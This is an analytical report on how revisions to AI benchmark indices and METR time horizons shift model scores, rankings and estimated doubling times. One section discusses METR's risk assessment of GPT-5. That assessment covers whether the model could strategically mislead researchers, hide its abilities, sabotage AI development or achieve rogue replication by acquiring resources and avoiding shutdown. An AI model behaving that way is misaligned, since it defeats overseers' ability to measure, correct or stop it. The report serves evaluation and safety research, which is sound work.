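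Kwa objected that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected steady growth or a slight acceleration to fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and found that the four shapes still scored about the same, though none fitted a bend in the trend around 2024 well. METR defends its exponential trend by pointing to its original paper, where an exponential fitted horizons up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That result rules out some shapes but not a mild acceleration since then. It also doesn't help METR's case that most alternative analyses stay within its intervals, because those intervals are for models it has already tested, and the growth curves differ mainly in their predictions for models that nobody has built yet.

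## Recomputing combined indices and head-to-head ratings

A model's combined index score or head-to-head rating can change when the evaluator adds other models or tests, even if the model's existing results stay the same.

Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so their combined scores depend on estimates of how hard each benchmark is. A score of 60% on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 80% on an easy one, but evaluators can only tell which is harder from models that took both. New results change the difficulty estimates, and therefore the scores of all models that depend on them.

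### How the Epoch Capabilities Index places a model

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's success curve. C is the model's ability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together, using only benchmark scores.

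The formula depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change its predictions. Stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match wouldn't change them either. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale with two reference points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An invented example shows how adding a new model can change the ratings of older ones. Two benchmarks, A and B, have the same slope. A model scores 80% on a benchmark if its rating is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 20% if its rating is 10 points below.

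| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Ability before N | Ability after N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reference | 20% | – | 130 | 130 |
| Upper reference | 80% | – | 150 | 150 |
| M | 50% | 20% | 140 | 137.5 |
| X | – | 50% | 150 | 145 |
| N (added later) | 50% | 50% | – | 142.5 |

At first, only M has been tested on both benchmarks. Its 50% on A puts it at 140, and its 20% on B implies that B's difficulty is 150. X scored 50% on B, so it is at 150, level with the upper reference model. Then the tester adds N, whose results imply that the two benchmarks are equally hard. A least-squares fit now puts B's difficulty at 145, halfway between the values implied by M's results and N's. X loses 5 points and M loses 2.5, although neither has a new result.

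Correcting a reference model's results also changes other models' scores. Suppose the tester has only benchmark A, and a regrade raises the upper reference model from 80% to 90%. That model stays at 150 by definition, so a model that scored 50% drops from 140 to 137.7.

Scores far from both reference points can change the most when a reference model's results are revised. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record with 174, according to Epoch AI. If new results for GPT-5 widened the underlying gap between the two reference models by 10%, and nothing else changed, Fable 5.2's score would drop to 170.

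When Epoch AI launched the index, its rough plan was to keep the two reference values as it added benchmarks, according to a comment on its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its *FAQ* leaves open the possibility of revisiting them.

### How far old scores have moved

The FAQ warns that scores "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". It doesn't list past shifts, but Epoch AI has published articles with the full table of scores at the time. Three of these tables, from about October 2025, the end of 2025 and about August 2026, let readers follow individual models.

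| Model | October 2025 | End of 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 146.2 | 145.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 149.9 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 154.0 | 153.1 |

LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023, lost almost 5 points and then regained them. Meta's three larger LLaMA models and another early model, Falcon-7B, also fell by about 3 to 5 points in the first step and then partly or mostly recovered. Because so many old models shifted together, the cause was probably a change at the lower end of the scale rather than new results for each model.

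Part of the first drop may come from a change of reference point. In October, Epoch AI scored each reasoning setting separately and used GPT-5 at its medium setting as the reference, with the high setting scoring 149.6. By the end of the year, it gave each model one score and labeled the reference model "GPT-5 (high)" in the table. Moving the reference from medium to high would have lowered LLaMA-7B by only about 0.6 points, so most of the drop must have another cause. The drop was well within the uncertainty, since LLaMA-7B's interval at the end of 2025 ran from 66 to 101.

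Shifts near the top are smaller, but so are the gaps between models. In October, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 2 points ahead of o3. By the end of the year o3 was ahead, perhaps because Epoch AI had stopped scoring its settings separately. Gemini 3 Pro then lost a 2-point lead over GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was only weeks old at the end of 2025, so new results for it probably explain part of that reversal. The intervals for those two models overlapped in both tables, so neither table reliably ranked one above the other.

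The choice of benchmarks can also reverse the ranking of two models, even when scores are not refit over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index, adding hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, even for the same model.

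### FrontierMath's two versions in the index

Epoch AI lists the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately, so each can have its own difficulty and slope. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, records that the new version came out with scores for a selection of notable models. Putting all the scores under one name would give both versions the same difficulty, and models with only an old score would look too weak next to models with a new one.

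Separate entries don't remove the old version's errors, though. Under the ECI formula, a strong enough model can score 100%, which was impossible on a benchmark with so many wrong answers. Suppose a sound benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capability scores of 160 and 170 would score 88% and 98% on it. If 40% of the problems were impossible to pass, they would score 53% and 59%. On a curve with the same slope that rises to 100%, that difference corresponds to a capability gap of about one point, when the true gap is ten.

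In practice the effect is smaller because other benchmarks also constrain the estimates, and the fit can change the faulty benchmark's slope. Keeping the old version in the index can still compress differences between the strongest models tested on it.

### The November 2026 change to a Bayesian fit

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched from a frequentist to a Bayesian method for estimating the quantities in the formula. The new method calculates how probable each possible value is, given the data. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

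Epoch AI now publishes the average of each model's distribution, with a 90% interval. It can also calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1. A ranking that puts Astra above Opus 5.5 therefore has a 28% chance of being wrong, even if the statistical model is right.

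For models stronger than GPT-4, scores changed by about 1 point on average. Astra's published score rose from the 166 that Lee reported to 169. Epoch AI found that the new method did not notably change any frontier model's score, so new benchmark results for Astra or for other models probably explain much of the increase.

The new method is sensitive to how perfect scores are handled, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). Epoch AI models benchmark scores with a statistical distribution that can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so it first *clips* the data, replacing 100% with 99.9% and 0% with 0.1%.

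The choice of 99.9% is somewhat arbitrary, but it could matter. ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on it corresponds to an ability 33 points above its difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 22 points above. The model's other results reduce the effect of that 11-point difference, but less so for models with many perfect scores, which are at the top of the ranking.

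Epoch AI limits the problem by requiring at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model. The fit still includes perfect scores from models that qualify. As benchmarks saturate, new models will have more perfect scores and fewer between 10% and 90%, so the clipping rule will matter more unless Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests.

### Artificial Analysis replaces the components

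Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It takes a weighted average of scores on a set of evaluations that is fixed within each numbered version of the index. With one exception, adding a new model therefore doesn't affect the other models' scores, but a new version can change every score at once.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Added or changed | Removed |
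|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Tests of economically useful work, recall without guessing, and reasoning | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (coding) |
| 4.1 | 16 June | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking, GDPval-AA v2, new weights | The predecessors of these three tests, and one other evaluation |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New grader models, a newer τ³-Bench Banking | – |
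| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase (office work), GDP.pdf (long documents), more weight on private test sets | GPQA Diamond |
| 5.0 | By 1 November | Equal weights for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability | – |

The exception is GDPval-AA, which rates models with *Elo* scores. These come from head-to-head comparisons, so a model's score depends on the models it is compared with. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reset the baseline of these scores in version 4.1.

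Version 4.0 brought the largest documented change in score levels. VentureBeat describes it as a major overhaul that removed three tests AI companies had long cited in their marketing. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a ...*. GPT-5.2 led with 50, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48.

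lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a third-party copy of the ranking, shows that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 61 on version 4.0 by 31 May. In August, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1. Someone who compared only the top scores, 73 at the start of the year and 63 in August, would conclude that the best models had got worse.

Even the comparison between 61 and 63 is unreliable. Version 4.1 introduced harder tests, which tend to lower scores, and version 4.1.1's new graders raised scores slightly. The real gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may well be larger than 2 points. Epoch AI's August table has Opus 5 almost 4 points ahead, but points on the two indices aren't equivalent.

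Changing the weights alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose model P scores 95 on exam questions and 40 on computer tasks, while model Q scores 85 and 48. With equal weights, P leads by 67.5 to 66.5. If the tester gives computer tasks three quarters of the weight, Q leads by 57.3 to 53.8. P's combined score falls by about 14 points and Q's by about 9, although the tester hasn't rerun either model.

Real indices disagree in this way about the three leading models at the start of 2026. Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.2 first, Opus 4.5 second and Gemini 3 Pro third. Epoch AI's table from about the same time put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 behind both. Artificial Analysis described rankings as "largely consistent" after the August update, but that update kept the overall choice of tests and changed the graders and the version of one test.

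Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it. A saturated test adds nearly the same amount to every strong model's average, so removing it lowers those averages but barely changes the models' ranking. The new tests can change the ranking because models' scores on them still differ widely.

The current version, 5.0.1, combines nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis. Older models don't always get a score on a new version. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models, keeps a separate record for each index version. He enters "N/A" for a model with no published 5.0 total, even if it had a score on 4.3.2. Some of the totals he records are Artificial Analysis's estimates for models it hasn't yet tested independently.

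### Arena refits the same votes

Arena, formerly LMArena, has no answer key. It shows a user two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The *Bradley-Terry* model turns these votes into ratings, using the following probability that model i beats model j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

R is a model's rating. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, covers such paired comparisons alongside item-response theory, the family of methods behind the ECI. The mathematics is very similar, except that the opponent's rating replaces the benchmark's difficulty.

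Until December 2023, Arena used Elo updates, a method from chess that adjusts two ratings after each contest:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. If two models start at 1,000 with K = 32 and each beats the other once, the model that won last finishes about 3 points ahead. The first vote moves the winner to 1,016 and the loser to 984. The lower-rated model then wins the second vote, and because that result is less expected, the ratings move slightly further, to about 998.5 and 1,001.5.

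Arena switched to fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to all the votes at once because its earlier method gave recent votes more influence. That weighting is reasonable for chess players, whose strength changes, but a fixed version of an AI model doesn't change. After the refit, the order of the votes no longer affected the ratings.

A model's rating still depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose X and Y each win half their contests against each other, so both are rated 1,000. Arena then adds Z, which wins half its contests against Y but loses to X 64% of the time. No set of three ratings fits these results exactly. If each pair has the same number of votes and Y stays at 1,000, the best fit puts X at about 1,033 and Z at about 967. X is now rated about 33 points above Y, although there have been no new votes between them.

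In August 2024, Arena began adjusting its ratings for style, because voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold text. It added the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to its rating formula. The adjusted rating estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. For example, a model that wins 60% of its contests against another leads it by 70 points. If 50 of those points come from longer answers, its adjusted lead is 20 points and its expected win rate is 53%.

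Refitting the same votes this way moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Presentation had apparently contributed a good deal to the small models' earlier positions.

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and adjusting for length can remove some of that advantage along with the effect of padding. The unadjusted rating is the better guide to which answers users prefer as the models write them, while the adjusted rating is probably better for comparing the substance of the answers.

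### One current scale or a lasting number

The three methods hold different things constant.

| | Held fixed | Re-estimated | Access to earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Two reference models, at 130 and 150 | All other abilities, and every difficulty and slope | Full tables in some older articles |
| Artificial Analysis | Tests and weights within a version | Scores when the version changes | Numbered versions, but some models have no score on the newest |
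| Arena | Existing votes, and one overall rating level | All ratings, and the style effects | Some votes are public, so outsiders can refit part of the record |

Epoch AI's *Overview* adds that the code for its index is public. Reproducing an old score also requires the benchmark results as they stood on the day it was calculated.

The main argument for continual refitting is that it keeps all models on one scale. Epoch AI's index covered 39 benchmarks and 147 models in October 2025 and now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. A new result can improve old estimates as well as new ones, so a model that had few results at release doesn't keep a poor first estimate. With fixed versions, there may be no version that includes both a new model and an old one that someone wants to compare.

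Recomputing an index can soon make a cited score outdated. Lee's article gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, which was accurate when Lee wrote it, but the current index lists 169. Mixing scores from the two dates also distorts comparisons. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 5 points above Astra's current score and 8 points above its earlier one.

After some refits, old scores cannot be converted to new ones. *Changelog* (2026), the version history of a smaller index called NCRI, distinguishes between two kinds of release. One only relabelled the scale, so a simple formula could convert the scores, while a refit in September 2026 changed most ranks. It warns that numbers from before and after the refit "may not share a table".

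Continual refitting works better for comparing models across several years, because their scores differ by tens of points and refitting usually shifts them only slightly. It is a poor basis for ranking one model first. In Lee's article, the top three models scored 166, 164 and 162, and Astra's score later moved by 3 points.

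## Whether rankings and risk conclusions survived

People mostly use published scores to judge which of two models is better, or whether a model is dangerous. A revision can change every score without changing either conclusion.

### Counting reversed pairs

To compare two rankings, take every pair of models with scores under both methods and count the pairs that change order. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Kendall's tau* turns the count into a single number:

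τ = 1 − 2 · (reversed pairs) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 if no pair reverses, 0 if half of them do, and −1 if the whole order flips.

In January 2026, METR published both a TH1 and a TH1.1 horizon for seven models. None of the 21 pairs of models changed order between the two versions, so tau is 1. Adding GPT-4o, which METR also ran on both suites, makes 28 pairs, and none of them changed order.

The gaps between models changed much more than their order. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 fell from a factor of 2.1 under TH1 to 1.5 under TH1.1. GPT-4 1106's lead over the earlier GPT-4 0314 fell from a factor of 1.6 to 1.03 (3.6 minutes against 3.5). The revised scores no longer show that the later GPT-4 is clearly better, though it still ranks higher.

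A tau of 1 is also limited evidence that the rankings are stable, because few of these pairs were likely to reverse. Among the five later models, GPT-5's score rose the most (by a factor of 1.55) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's the least (1.07), so the ratio between any two scores changed by a factor of at most 1.45. Only o3 and Opus 4, at 94 and 86 minutes, were within that factor of each other. The two GPT-4 snapshots were far below all five.

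The chance that a pair reverses is roughly:

P(reversal) = Φ(−g / (s · √2))

Here g is the log of the ratio between the two old scores, s is the standard deviation of the model-specific shifts on the same scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the five later models, s is about 0.15. o3 and Opus 4 therefore had a 34% chance of changing places, and o3 and GPT-5 had a 3% chance. The expected number of reversals across all ten pairs is 0.4, so finding none was the most likely result.

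Wide confidence intervals are a poor guide to how stable a ranking is. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap heavily under TH1.1, but much of the uncertainty is shared between the two models, as METR points out in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Where the order changed

The table gives the same count for other cases that have scores under both methods. LLM Reference and Digital Applied (2026) compiled the FrontierMath scores.

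| Change | Models | Pairs | Reversed | τ | Which pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, TH1 to TH1.1 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 1 | – |
| METR, Vivaria to Inspect, TH1 tasks | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | – |
| METR, Vivaria to Inspect, TH1.1 tasks | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 to v2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | GPT-5.5 Pro passes Google's AI co-mathematician |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard to adapted setup | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra pass Claude Fable 5.2 |
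| Epoch Capabilities Index, October to end of 2025 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | o3 passes Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2025 to August 2026 | 7 | 21 | 1 | 0.90 | GPT-5.2 passes Gemini 3 Pro |

The tau values can't be compared fairly between testers. With four models, a single reversal lowers tau by 0.33. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI-3 setups side by side as alternatives, while the changes in Epoch AI's index partly reflect new benchmark results. The index rows also cover only a few models from a much larger table.

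Both reversals in the index involved close scores, with leads of at most about 2 points before and after. On FrontierMath, the co-mathematician's lead of four problems became a deficit of one, a small change on a benchmark where each problem is worth 2.4 points. In the lower tiers, which have 285 private problems according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, each problem is worth only 0.35 points.

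Near-ties can also come from problems that fail to complete. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has accepted FrontierMath runs in which this happens to up to 2% of the problems. It correctly considers this well within the usual standard error, but these failures could account for a lead of a point or so.

The table omits Epoch AI's January 2026 repair of two Tier 4 problems because complete scores from before and after aren't available. No model gained more than two problems, so only models one problem apart could change places, and models two apart could end up tied.

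ARC-AGI-3 is the exception to the pattern of near-ties. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 18.5 points in the standard setup, but the adapted setup reverses the order because the standard software discards reasoning that some models depend on more than others. Even a large lead can be reversed when a change in method affects one model much more than the other.

When METR dropped seven faulty tasks from TH1 as a check, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by about the same percentage, so the two models stayed in the same order and the ratio between their horizons barely changed.

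Rankings on large public leaderboards change much more easily. When Hugging Face regraded its mathematics scores, it had nearly three models for every possible score. If the models were spread evenly across those scores, about 170 models that each gained the average of 61 correct answers would overtake a model that gained none. Arena's adjustment for style also affected some models far more than others.

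### Comparing a new score with an old one

Mixing scores from different method versions can produce a ranking that appears in neither version. Under TH1, Claude Opus 4.1 had a longer horizon than o3, 114 minutes compared with 94. TH1.1 raised o3's horizon to 121 minutes, but METR's January table has no TH1.1 figure for Opus 4.1. A list of each model's latest available figure would therefore rank o3 first, entirely because of the 27 minutes it gained in the revision.

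Only a rerun of Opus 4.1 can show whether it is ahead of o3 under TH1.1. The five later models that METR reran gained 23% on average, which would put Opus 4.1 at about 140 minutes. But their gains varied so much that anything from about 90 to 220 minutes would be unsurprising, and o3's 121 is well inside that range.

METR's January table lists five models with only a TH1 figure, which can be paired with the seven that have both. Of these 35 pairs, three change order if the seven get their new figures and the five keep their old ones:

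| Pair | Both under TH1 | Mixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 94 and 114 min | 121 and 114 min |
| o3 and Grok 4 | 94 and 109 min | 121 and 109 min |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 138 and 173 min | 214 and 173 min |

A fourth pair almost reversed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 122 minutes, stays one minute ahead of o3. So mixing versions reversed 3 of 35 pairs, while the revision itself reversed none of 21. The last row is the most misleading, because it makes OpenAI's newer model look worse than its predecessor. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its current results in early February, so that comparison is no longer needed.

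The mistake usually favours the model with the newer score if the revision raised scores in that range. Among weak models in January, it would have favoured the model with the older score, because both GPT-4 snapshots' scores fell.

### The models left out

A reversal in ranking can show up only if the evaluator scores both models again. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 TH1 models, and some of those it left out were well behind the best models when they were released.

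That selection makes rankings look more stable. By METR's count, 17 of the 33 models had been state of the art, compared with 11 of the 14 in the TH1.1 set. A state-of-the-art model has to score higher than the earlier ones, so these models tend to be spaced apart, while the others cluster in the gaps between them. Among the five later models with both figures, only one pair is within a factor of 1.4. Adding the five that have only TH1 figures puts nine models in the range from 56 to 173 minutes, several of them a few minutes apart.

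Assuming the same spread of shifts, the formula for reversals gives 3.7 expected reversals among the 45 pairs formed by the ten later models, compared with 0.4 among the five that METR reran. These figures are rough because the shifts may not be independent or normally distributed. Although there were no reversals among the models METR tested twice, a complete rerun would probably have changed the order of several pairs.

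Epoch AI found that rankings stayed broadly similar on the corrected FrontierMath, but this finding covers only the models it had rescored. According to Backlist, the first models rescored did not include Claude Fable 5 or the GPT Pro models, which Epoch AI promised to add shortly. These are the models readers most want to compare.

METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. By May 2026, for example, it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI.

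### What METR concluded about GPT-5

An August 2025 assessment of GPT-5 relied partly on a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which METR later raised by 55%.

OpenAI lists METR's four main conclusions in its safety documentation for GPT-5. METR judged the model unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also judged the model unlikely to be able to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development, and unlikely to be capable of *rogue replication*, which means acquiring the resources to run independently of people and avoiding shutdown. Finally, METR concluded that these judgments held with some margin and would probably remain true after a further improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5.

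These levels of concern are not defined in hours, but METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a reference point for the tenfold speed-up and rogue replication, though not for sabotage. METR considers a 50% horizon of 20 hours still below what is necessary for catastrophic risk by those two routes. GPT-5's original figure would have had to increase almost ninefold to reach even 20 hours, and the revision multiplied it by 1.55.

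The table applies harsher tests to both figures. The timing error is ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times.

| GPT-5's 50% horizon, in hours | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Upper limit of the 95% interval | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Estimate plus another step like o3 to GPT-5 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Estimate with the timing error | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Upper limit with the timing error | 10.8 | 18.4 |

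Every figure is below 20 hours, including the last, which assumes that two things went wrong at once. METR's later correction to its curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons, which further supports the conclusion. The conclusions about research speed-up and rogue replication therefore still hold comfortably after the revision. The new horizon has little effect on the conclusion about deception and sabotage, which rested more on other evidence, such as a review of 789 runs for signs that the model was hiding its abilities.

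The margin in the fourth conclusion held up less well as a way of stating a limit. Under TH1, the step from o3 to GPT-5 was a factor of 1.47, so one more such step would have taken a model to 3.4 hours. The revision then put GPT-5 itself at 3.6 hours, a change larger than the whole margin, and increased the step from o3 to GPT-5 to a factor of 1.77. METR later acknowledged a related problem, that defining a margin by capability gains is circular, and said that calendar time or computing power would be a better basis.

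TH1 also had little room to measure models more capable than GPT-5. METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real model's result on each task, and its horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. TH1 could show that a model's horizon was far below 20 hours, but it could hardly have measured a horizon above that.

Later evidence also supports METR's first conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in October 2026, when far stronger models were in use, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. It would be surprising if GPT-5 had been capable of a tenfold speed-up a year earlier. However, a speed-up in researchers' work may not produce an equal speed-up in capabilities, for instance if researchers lack computing power. Outsiders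 also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a thinner margin. This time METR extrapolated six months ahead, to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. If a revision had raised that figure by 55%, as happened with GPT-5's, the worst case would have been almost 21 hours. METR considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophic risk. Exceeding 20 hours wouldn't have shown that the models were dangerous, but METR would have needed a new argument above that level.

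METR's March 2026 correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, moving it from above the forecast's worst case to below it. Neither figure is a proper test of the forecast, which covered OpenAI's models on TH1, because Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's model and METR scored it on TH1.1. The estimate also could not have ruled out a horizon above 20 hours, since its interval reached 66 hours.

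Revisions also come late for decisions about release. METR published GPT-5's new figure more than five months after the model came out. METR pointed out that even its original assessment, done before release, would have come too late for the best precautions if it had found serious risks, because by then a developer can already be using a model internally and thieves can already steal it.

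## Whether estimates of the rate of progress survived

Many forecasts depend more on how fast time horizons grow than on any one model's horizon. METR's January 2026 revision kept the models in the same order but shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

### How two revised scores tilt a line

Two models are enough to show the effect:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

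OpenAI released GPT-4 0314 and GPT-5 877 days apart. Under TH1, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes between the two models, or 4.7 doublings at about 188 days each. Under TH1.1, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings at about 148 days each.

The 35% fall in GPT-4's score and the 55% rise in GPT-5's each added about 0.63 of a doubling to the measured growth between the two models. If METR had revised only one of the scores, the doubling time would have been about 165 days.

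A revision of this size changes the doubling time less when the models are further apart in time. If they had been twice as far apart, with twice as many doublings between them under TH1, the same two changes would have shortened the doubling time from 188 days to 165 instead of 148.

### METR's fitted trends

METR fits a line through many models and gives three versions with different starting dates. The table adds the growth per year implied by each doubling time, calculated as 2^(365 / doubling time in days). Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gives them.

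| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

METR describes the change since 2023 as "20% more rapid" progress. Strictly, the doubling time is about 20% shorter, so the number of doublings per year rises from 2.2 to 2.8, which makes growth 26% faster. The yearly growth factor rises by about 50%.

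METR fitted the two lines to slightly different sets of models, but this doesn't seem to explain any of the change. Fitting a line to only the seven models with both scores gives a doubling time of 174 days under TH1 and 138 under TH1.1, the same 21% reduction.

For the five of those models that came out in 2025, the doubling time falls only slightly, from 122 days to 118. Five models in nine months give a very imprecise slope, but the comparison shows that the revision steepened the overall trend mostly by widening the gap between the GPT-4 generation and the models of 2025.

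METR notes that the new doubling time is within the old interval, but it is inside by only two days, and the old estimate of 165 days is outside the new interval. The earlier formula for the uncertainty of a difference, applied to the logarithms of the doubling times, puts the change at 1.4 standard errors if the suites are treated as independent and 2.2 if the 115 unchanged tasks count as overlap. Because the suites do overlap, chance in the selection of tasks is a poor explanation, which supports METR's view that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty. On that view, 165 days was a valid estimate for the old set of tasks.

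### The spliced trend since 2019

The doubling time of 196 days for the whole period looks like the most robust number in the table, partly because METR didn't rerun any model from before 2023. To extend the TH1.1 trend back to 2019, it used the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new horizons for every later model.

Those three models therefore have identical scores in both fits, and they strongly influence the slope because they are so far from the other models in time. Adding them to the seven models above dilutes the revision, and the same seven changes now shorten the doubling time by only about 3%, from 196 days to 190. The two GPT-4 snapshots are near the middle of the longer period, so lowering their horizons hardly changes the slope.

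If a full rerun on the new suite had halved the three early models' horizons, roughly what happened to the GPT-4 snapshots, the doubling time would have been about 174 days. The old figure would probably have held up better than that, because models as weak as GPT-2 mostly pass tasks that take a person seconds, and METR added no tasks to the set containing those.

In the spliced series, GPT-4's horizon is lower than in the original and GPT-3.5's is unchanged, so growth looks slower before GPT-4 and faster after it. METR found that a straight line fits the spliced series slightly less well than it fit the original.

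### The March 2026 correction

METR's removal of the penalty on steep curves lowered the newest models' 50% horizons most, which made the trend line slightly less steep. METR's note on the correction gives no new doubling time, but the two-point calculation can be used for a rough estimate. If GPT-5's horizon fell by 20%, the largest reduction METR mentions for recent models, the doubling time between GPT-4 0314 and GPT-5 would rise from 148 days to 156. If GPT-4's horizon also rose by 10%, the doubling time would be 160 days. January's revision had shortened the doubling time by 40 days, so the correction would have undone roughly a fifth to a third of that change.

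Outside refits of the TH1.1 data give doubling times close to METR's January figure of 131 days. Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates about four months. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a personal project, reports 121 days using METR's logistic curve and 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. METR's January set had 14 models, so the ten-day difference doesn't measure the effect of the correction.

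The same project also tried an isotonic fit, which assumes only that success rates fall as tasks get longer, without specifying the shape of the curve. This lengthened the doubling time of the 50% horizon by 7%, from 121 days to 130, and shortened that of the 80% horizon by 8%, from 121 days to 111.

### New models or new method?

METR's first paper, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2 tasks. Some of that difference comes from method, so the two figures alone don't show that progress has become twice as fast.

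A good part of the measured speed-up doesn't come from METR's new tasks. In August 2025, before METR changed its suite, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. All three figures come from the old method, so new tasks can't explain the differences between them.

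Doublings per year make the steps easier to add up:

| Estimate | Doublings per year | What changed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, TH1, since 2019 | 1.7 | – |
| January 2026, TH1, since 2023 | 2.2 | Newer models, later starting date |
| January 2026, TH1.1, since 2023 | 2.8 | Task suite and software |
| November 2026, TH1.1 and TH2 | 3.3 | Newer models, new tasks, the March correction |

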